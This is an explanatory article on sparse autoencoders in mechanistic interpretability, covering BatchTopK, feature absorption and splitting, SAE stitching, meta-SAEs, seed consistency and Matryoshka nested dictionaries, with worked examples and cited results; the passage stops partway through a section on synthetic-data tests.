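# Meta-SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders: how feature dictionaries handle general and specific concepts

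## Sparse autoencoders, BatchTopK and the errors that sparsity encourages

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can understand. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands of them, and uses only a few at any moment. BatchTopK, meta-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs extended the technique in 2024 and 2025. Much of this work is motivated by the problem that a dictionary should hold general concepts ("punctuation mark") as well as specific ones ("comma"), but standard training tends to damage the general ones.

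### Activation vectors and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that every layer revises. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. SAE researchers often take their vectors from the residual stream, the main channel through the model, to which each layer adds its results.

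Trying to interpret a model by examining individual neurons, units that each output one number, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and knowing that one is active reveals little about the text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of a larger number of features have to overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

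If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Researchers don't know these directions in advance. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to find them, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently did the same in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

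An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the value of one latent in the dictionary. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with the latent's encoder direction (one row of $W_{enc}$) and adds a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. A latent with a value above zero is active. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its decoder direction (one column of $W_{dec}$), sums the products and adds a bias. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width, and the average number active per token is the L0.

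Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs use the third to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing on any input. The first two terms conflict because, for a given dictionary size, fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction.

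The loss does not measure whether a latent has a clear meaning. People label latents after training by looking at the text on which they fire. Cunningham and colleagues automated this by having a language model describe each latent from sample texts, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. By this test, SAE latents were far easier to describe than the vector's own entries, random directions or principal components, though the advantage shrank through the layers and was minimal in the last one. Sparsity is therefore a proxy for interpretability that often works, and the errors described later in this section come from the cases where it doesn't.

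### The people and the dates

Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask developed BatchTopK in 2024 with Neel Nanda, their mentor in MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a research training programme. The ML Anthology catalogue lists their BatchTopK and SAE-stitching papers under NeurIPS 2024 workshops. A paper on whether SAEs find canonical units, a hypothetical unique set of indivisible features, followed at ICLR 2025. Noa Nabeshima published the first account of Matryoshka SAEs, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, in December 2024, with funding from Lightspeed Grants. A week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) presented their own version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. They had developed it independently, at the same time and under the same name, in an extension of their MATS project. Bussmann and Nabeshima then worked with Adam Karvonen and Nanda on a joint paper,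 *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML 2025.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

SAE designs differ mainly in how they select the active latents. Early designs used the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and a penalty on the sum of all activations (the L1 norm). The penalty uses this sum because the number of active latents gives training no usable gradient. But it also pushes every activation towards zero, so the SAE underestimates how strongly features are present.

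Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the main loss is reconstruction error alone.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active latents directly, and an approximate gradient makes training possible. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, but the researcher can control L0 only through the penalty's weight $\lambda$, and may need several training runs to reach the desired L0.

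### BatchTopK

TopK keeps exactly k latents active on every token, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens this rule by applying the limit to each training batch instead of each token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK pools all the activations, keeps the n × k largest and sets the others to zero. The average is still k latents per token, but some tokens can use more and others fewer.

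Suppose k = 2 and the dictionary has four latents. In a batch of two tokens, the first has activations (5, 4, 3, 1) and the second has (2, 0.5, 0.2, 0). Both rules keep four activations in total.

| Rule | First token keeps | Second token keeps |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 |

TopK discards an activation of 3 on the first token and keeps one of 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK does better by keeping the 3 and discarding the 0.5. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference in terms of penalties on activity. A TopK SAE in effect sets a separate penalty for each token, while a BatchTopK SAE sets one for the whole batch.

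The rule has an awkward consequence once training is over. Whether a latent is active on a token depends on which other tokens happen to share the batch, and an analyst who wants to know what the model represents at one word does not want the answer to change with the company it keeps. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule at inference, when the finished SAE is in use, with a single global threshold:

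$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{\,z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\,\}\right]$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the activation of latent j on token i of batch $X$, after the selection. The threshold θ is the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest activation that survived in each batch. In the example the smallest survivor is 2. If other batches gave similar values, θ would be about 2, and a new token with activations (2.6, 2.3, 1.9, 0) would keep its first two regardless of what else was in the batch. After training, a BatchTopK SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold.

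Bussmann and colleagues used activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a newer and larger model from Google. They trained every SAE on one billion tokens of web text, in batches of 4,096. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 or 24,576 latents, the Gemma dictionary had 16,384, and k was 16, 32 or 64. They measured the reconstruction error and the cross-entropy degradation, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

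BatchTopK beat TopK on both models. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, on both measures and at every sparsity level. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed the vectors better than JumpReLU at all three values of k, but it degraded cross-entropy less only at k = 16. JumpReLU did better on cross-entropy at 32 and 64, so a smaller squared error does not guarantee that an SAE has kept the information the model uses. The sparsity levels of the two designs also matched only approximately, because the experimenters had to tune JumpReLU's penalty to approach each L0.

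The best evidence for the idea behind BatchTopK is that the number of active latents varied widely between tokens, from one to more than 80. The low counts came largely from the marker that opens every text, where there is little to describe because no text has come before it. TopK would still have activated its fixed number of latents there.

Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find BatchTopK latents as easy to interpret as TopK latents, but they expected so because the two designs are very similar. Researchers still use BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, including the threshold, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with three other standard designs on models up to Qwen3-8B.

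### Splitting, absorption and composition

BatchTopK distributes a budget of active latents more sensibly, but the budget still rewards describing each token with as few latents as possible, which leads to three kinds of distortion.

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues saw it with base64, a scheme that writes data as strings of letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for such strings, while their 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encoded ASCII text.

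Researchers disagree about how much harm splitting does. Bricken and colleagues were fairly unconcerned and suggested that a small dictionary could summarize a large one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and their colleagues object that if a "punctuation mark" latent splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for a concept that the language model may well use. In her own post, Nabeshima had made the practical point that someone tracing how a model uses the fact that a token is a name would rather follow one "name" latent than a hundred latents for particular names.

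Feature absorption is harder to defend, because the general latent survives and looks sound but fails to fire on some cases that a more specific latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and described an example in a Gemma 2 2B SAE. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S and fired on most of them, but not on "short". A latent for "short" and its variants fired instead. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent does when it fires.

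To check that the language model relied on this component, Chanin and colleagues gave it a spelling task and switched latents off one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before switching it off. The information about the letter had moved into the "short" latent, and nobody could have guessed this from the main latent's label. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes a typical case in which a latent fires on 95% of words that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Such gaps are a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector, for instance of deceptive behaviour.

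Feature composition is the merging of independent features into one latent, such as "red" and "triangle" into "red triangle". These features don't form a hierarchy, since neither implies the other, but merging them similarly reduces the number of active latents. For three colours and three shapes, a faithful dictionary needs six latents, two of which are active for each object, while a composed dictionary needs nine, one for each combination, with only one active. A wider dictionary has room for these extra latents. Meta-SAEs, which decompose the decoder directions of another SAE, can be used to look for such compounds.

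Chanin and colleagues measured absorption across hundreds of SAEs, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, and SAEs they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. For each letter, they took the words that a simple supervised classifier got right but the letter's main latents missed entirely, then tested whether a single other latent carried the information. Every SAE design they tested showed absorption, and no setting removed it. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. Raising L0, which makes an SAE less sparse, reduced absorption and helped the first-letter latents catch more of the right words, but they also fired on more of the wrong ones. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly.

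### Why absorption pays

A small example shows the incentive. Let p be the direction of a parent feature ("starts with S") and c the direction of a child feature ("short"), where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. The input is p with probability 0.3, p + c with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise, so the child never occurs without the parent.

A faithful SAE has one latent with decoder direction p and another with decoder direction c, and both fire on the input p + c. In an absorbing SAE, the child latent has decoder direction p + c, so it supplies both features by itself, and the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present. An encoder direction of p − c for the parent latent is enough to produce this behavior, because it gives the latent a value of 1 on the input p and 0 on the input p + c.

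| Input | Probability | Active latents, faithful SAE | Active latents, absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| zero | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. The absorbing one has an L0 of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so any training method that rewards sparsity favors it, even though its first latent means "starts with S, except for short".

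Chanin and colleagues proved a general version, in which absorption can be partial. The degree of absorption, δ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The parent latent has encoder direction p − δc, and the child latent has decoder direction c + δp. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty, with the probabilities above, is proportional to 0.5 − 0.1δ. Each small increase in δ therefore lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move steadily towards complete absorption. Many SAEs don't allow the child's decoder direction to grow longer as δ rises. If its length must stay at 1, the child latent has to fire more strongly, but complete absorption still lowers the penalty from 0.5 to about 0.44.

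TopK and BatchTopK SAEs can also benefit from absorption, even though they have no L1 penalty and their L0 is fixed in advance, because a latent that absorption frees on one input can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on artificial data with twelve features, one of which was the child of another, and found a clear absorption pattern. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another of their simulations, which used an L1 penalty, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent still fired when both features were present, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

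A later theoretical paper, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), supports the view that absorption comes from the objective rather than from an accident of training. In its analysis, parent and child features that fire together are almost never a stable part of an optimal sparse dictionary. Absorption replaces them with a stable pair of features that never fire together, "parent without child" and "child". On this view, absorption is a special case of splitting in which one of the pieces fires only when none of the others do.

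For the same reason, the usual scores for SAEs are hard to trust where absorption is concerned. Researchers commonly rank designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, as in the BatchTopK experiments, and absorption improves that score. Gao and colleagues pointed out that, in the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width with a single active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. Nabeshima concluded that an SAE that keeps its parent latents intact, including one trained with her own nested-dictionary method, will probably look worse on the standard plot of variance explained against L0.

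## SAE stitching and meta-SAEs: are latents complete and atomic?

Splitting, absorption and composition would matter less if they disappeared once an SAE was wide enough. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a sufficiently large dictionary might identify a set of "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no different set would do as well), complete (it includes every feature needed to explain the model) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They devised SAE stitching to test completeness and meta-SAEs to test atomicity, and concluded that SAEs have neither property. Their evidence on uniqueness looked more favorable to SAEs, but later studies found much less agreement between SAEs that were wider or of a different type.

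### How stitching works

A wider SAE can use its extra latents to describe things that a narrower one missed, or to describe the same things more finely. Anthropic researchers had seen both. One larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, while in another case a broad latent for mathematical text split into latents for kinds of mathematics. Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, proposed a way to separate the two groups, which the later paper developed:

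1. Take a latent in the larger SAE and compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Keep the highest value.
2. If that value is below a threshold, call the latent novel. If it is above, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE, with their encoders and decoders unchanged.
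4. Swap in the reconstruction latents. Simply adding them would represent the same information twice, so link every pair of latents across the two SAEs whose similarity exceeds the threshold, and exchange each connected group as a whole. If two larger latents both link to one smaller latent, the two replace the one.

The similarity score is a proxy for whether a latent adds new information. The direct test is to insert the latent and see whether the reconstruction error falls, but there are far too many combinations to try. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, after looking at where insertion stopped reducing the error and started increasing it. Bussmann and Leask described the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary.

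### What the wider dictionaries added

The main experiments used eight ReLU SAEs from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all trained with the same sparsity penalty on 300 million tokens of web text.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
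| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 counted as novel relative to the smallest, which has 768. Adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger SAE (0.293). The smaller SAE was missing something here, since a coarser description of the same content would not explain the difference in error.

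The threshold's "novel" label is more reliable than its "reconstruction" label. When Bussmann and Leask inserted latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error, but so did 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. If "novel" meant "lowers the error when added", 909 latents would qualify, or 59% instead of 43%. Some of the 281 may lower the error only because adding a near-duplicate offsets the shrinkage from the L1 penalty.

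In the joint Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues credit Leask and colleagues with finding that only one third of latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. But for the narrowest pair of SAEs, where the dictionary doubles from 768 to 1,536 latents, the share is 43%. The one-third figure probably comes from the original post, where Bussmann and Leask put the overall share at about 35%. Both figures would change with the threshold for counting a latent as novel.

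Leask and colleagues could move step by step from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one, and between the two Gemma Scope SAEs, by alternately adding and swapping latents. Adding latents raised L0 and swapping them lowered it. They write in the main text that swaps improve the error on average, but in an appendix that swaps generally make it worse.

The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is strong for the smaller ones but indirect for the largest, because stitching can reveal a gap only by comparison with a wider SAE. It is also unclear how to use the result. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from SAEs of several sizes into "Frankenstein's SAE" and retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but such stitched SAEs had much higher L0, which by itself improves reconstruction. One with 10,485 latents averaged 109.7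 active latents per token, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

Stitching also revealed a pattern that splitting doesn't explain. Some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had merged them. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, say "blue" and "square", has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just over the threshold. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each and would be labeled novel, so a novel latent may still be a combination of simpler ones.

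### Meta-SAEs

To look for compounds directly, the same group trained SAEs on other SAEs. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. A meta-SAE never sees text or the language model's activations. Its training data are the decoder directions of a finished SAE, and it approximates each direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few meta-latent directions $m_j$:

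$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j$$

Most of the coefficients $a_{ij}$ are zero. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, using BatchTopK to keep an average of four meta-latents active per direction. Each meta-latent is therefore active for about 85 directions on average, so the meta-SAE can't store each direction separately and must use components that many latents share. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

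The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues list six meta-latents for it, with these coefficients:

| Meta-latent | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

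Most of these entries make sense, though the physics is more about electricity than relativity, which Einstein is known for. The last entry resembles the spelling information that Chanin and colleagues found inside the "short" latent. If the six directions were perpendicular and had length 1, they would account for only about 37% of the Einstein direction's squared length. The rest might be specific to Einstein, or it might divide further.

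Other decompositions are less tidy. A latent for the Android operating system breaks into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The most frequently used meta-latent, active on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions on a larger scale, using 1,000 latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its active meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the decompositions do carry information about meaning. But the four wrong answers described random latents, which a rough sense of the topic is often enough to rule out. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description after seeing the latents that activated it, including the one to be identified.

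Many meta-latents point in nearly the same direction as a latent in an ordinary SAE of similar size, which has 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed only slightly worse. They took this as evidence that large SAEs build their latents out of the latents of smaller ones. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that a small SAE may therefore do much the same job as a meta-SAE. However, the two methods group latents differently. When the team linked latents of the large SAE that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, only about 29% of the links coincided.

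### Moving Tokyo to France

If meta-latents are real components, changing one of them should change one aspect of what the model does. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's knowledge of cities. The large SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed the country, language, continent and currency together, making France, French, Europe and the euro more likely completions of sentences about Tokyo.

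The meta-SAE divides the Tokyo latent into four components and the Paris latent into five, including a general "city" component that they share. The team removed three of Tokyo's components (city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan) and added the Paris component for features of Romance languages. GPT-2 then favored French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but still placed the city in Japan and in Asia. The edit reduced the probability of "Japan" relative to "France" from about 325 times as likely to less than three times as likely.

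Another edit, which removed the same three components and added one for "-us" substrings, is harder to explain. It made the model place Tokyo in France, with the French language and the euro, but still in Asia. The researchers noted that few capitals have that ending and called the explanation unsatisfactory.

They found these edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. Four attributes allow fifteen sets of changes, and the search found four of those sets: currency alone; currency and language; currency, language and country; and all four attributes. Each set contains the one before it, so no edit changed the country without also changing the language and currency. The edits gave finer control than swapping whole latents, but not independent control of each attribute. The test was informal, covering three cities in one small model, and the team did not measure how the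 edits affected the model's other abilities.

### Does a decomposition show that a latent is not atomic?

A commenter on the original post doubted the inference, arguing that a small, lossy meta-SAE could be fitted even to an ideal dictionary if some of its entries were rare enough to discard with little loss. One author replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find, but added that such a dictionary might be neither possible nor desirable.

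The reply is right about unrelated directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the closest of 2,304 other random directions, so that closest direction accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. Four meta-latents could explain only a small part of a dictionary of random directions, even after being trained on it. The meta-SAE explains far more, 55%, so the decoder directions clearly share structure.

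Shared structure doesn't necessarily mean shared parts, though. The Einstein latent has a similarity of 0.47 with a latent for Edison, and neither man is a component of the other. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues describe the problem using two philosophical accounts of concepts. On the containment account, "German" is part of "Einstein". On the inferential account, the two are only connected, so that thinking of one tends to lead to thinking of the other. The researchers sympathize with containment but take no firm position. They expect compound latents because the reasoning behind absorption also applies to Einstein, who always occurs together with the concepts of Germanness and physics. That argument leaves open whether the language model itself has an indivisible Einstein feature.

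The paper does not claim that meta-latents are the true atoms, and it allows that they may be only about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. A meta-SAE may itself learn common compounds, and one as large as the original dictionary would copy it. There is good evidence that many latents bundle information that other latents also carry, but much weaker evidence that the model computes with meta-latents as its units.

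Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalized the SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. A language model could then use descriptions of the latents somewhat better to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but squared error also rose by 9.3%. In one case, a latent for the word "too" split into two, for "excessively" and "also", but both scored lower than the original. A stronger penalty did more harm than good. Levinson also notes that Einstein may deserve a dictionary entry even if it can be broken down into simpler concepts, which is a fair argument against making atomicity the goal for every use.

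### Do different training runs agree?

The remaining condition is uniqueness. A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs found canonical units, changing the seed should hardly change the latents. Leask and colleagues reported that 94% of latents had a counterpart, with a similarity above 0.7, in another SAE of the same size. The submitted version of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* specifies that these were GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents and different seeds.

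In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found far less agreement. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and only 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another run finds.

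The SAEs' width and design matter more to the gap than the stricter pairing rule, which gave almost the same fraction as a simple nearest-neighbor rule. The 94% came from small ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose mainly used wider TopK ones. They confirmed that ReLU SAEs agree more and that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. If larger SAEs were converging on canonical units, agreement would rise instead. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide up activation space.

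*Position* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. It reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That score is a mean correlation between dictionaries, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of latents that pass a threshold.

The most detailed study so far comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%, and compared several designs:

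| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but have the worst reconstruction. BatchTopK SAEs are no more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Longer training helps, but about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

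Individually, the unstable latents matter little. They fire less often, tend to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and do little damage when removed, even in tests that removed four times as many of them as stable latents. They are not pure noise, because together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE represents that region with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes every case in real models.

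Combining runs can also improve agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the result. The stable dictionary this produced explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

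## Matryoshka SAEs: training nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that one large dictionary keeps the general latents that a small one would learn, whereas stitching and meta-SAEs are ways to find faults in dictionaries that have already been trained. The name Matryoshka refers to Russian nesting dolls and comes from Matryoshka representation learning, an earlier technique that trains a vector so that its first entries are useful without the rest.

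### How the training works

The order of the latents in an ordinary SAE means nothing, and shuffling them changes nothing. Matryoshka training gives the order a meaning:

1. Number the latents from 1 up to the dictionary size.
2. Choose several prefix sizes, the largest being the whole dictionary. The prefix of size m consists of the first m latents.
3. Run the encoder once, then reconstruct the input from each prefix alone, ignoring all later latents.
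4. Add up the squared errors of these reconstructions and train on the sum.

The loss that Bussmann and colleagues used in the joint paper's main experiment is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

$$\hat{x}_m = W_{dec}^{1:m}\,f(x)_{1:m} + b_{dec}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case with a single prefix.

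With five prefixes, the first latent affects all five reconstruction errors, while the last affects only one. Early latents therefore have to be useful on many inputs, while later ones can specialize. Gradient descent determines which concepts the latents at each position represent. BatchTopK selects the active latents once from the whole dictionary, so no prefix has its own sparsity limit. In the first Gemma 2 2B run described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the first 2,304 of 36,864 latents made up about two thirds of the active ones.

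Other versions treat sparsity and weighting differently. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write the loss with a separate sparsity penalty for each prefix. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025), who developed Matryoshka SAEs independently, apply a sparsity constraint only to the full dictionary and allow each prefix's error to have its own weight.

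### Why nesting discourages absorption

The earlier parent-child example shows the effect. The input is p ("starts with S") with probability 0.3, p + c ("short") with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. Both the faithful and the absorbing SAE now have a prefix that contains only the parent latent.

| | Faithful SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix error on p | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix error on p + c | 1 | 2 |
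| Expected prefix error | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L0 with both latents | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On the input p + c, the faithful parent latent reconstructs p and leaves out only c, which has a squared length of 1. The absorbing parent latent doesn't fire, so the prefix leaves out all of p + c, which has a squared length of 2. This input occurs a tenth of the time, so the expected squared errors are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively.

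Nesting increases the loss from absorption, but a strong enough sparsity penalty can still outweigh that increase. Suppose an L1 penalty of strength λ applies to the full dictionary. Ignoring the shrinkage it causes, the faithful SAE has a loss of 0.1 + 0.5λ and the absorbing one has a loss of 0.2 + 0.4λ, so the faithful SAE has the lower loss only if λ is below 1. If the penalty applies to each prefix separately, λ has to be below 0.5.

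The penalty for absorption also applies only when a prefix boundary separates the parent latent from the child latent. If both are in the same group, every prefix that contains one contains the other, so absorption is as advantageous as before.

For the short prefix, a direction tilted slightly from p towards c does better than the faithful latent, lowering the expected error from 0.1 to about 0.07. This is a small case of feature hedging, the mixing of correlated features when latents are scarce. *HiPACE* (2026) faces a related difficulty in a more general model, where its argument that a one-latent prefix learns the parent direction needs an additional assumption about the data or the optimization.

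### Random and fixed prefixes

Nabeshima used ten prefixes for every training batch. One was always the whole dictionary, and she sampled new sizes for the rest each time from a distribution that favored short prefixes. A boundary can therefore fall between any two latents, but she noted that it rarely falls between neighbors, so absorption between neighbors may persist. She also re-sorted the latents at every batch by how much they contributed to the reconstruction, but later doubted that this helped.

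Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used fixed prefixes and did not sort the latents. They expected fixed sizes to make training more stable but acknowledged that random sizes might prevent absorption within a group. In the joint paper's comparison of the two methods on Gemma, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse, so the main experiment used fixed prefixes.

### Tests with known features

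The simplest experiment in the joint paper uses artificial data. The features form a tree, and a child feature can appear only when its parent does. Each feature has its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and each input is the sum of the directions of the features present. Bussmann and colleagues trained two 20-latent SAEs, a standard one and a Matryoshka one with random prefixes.

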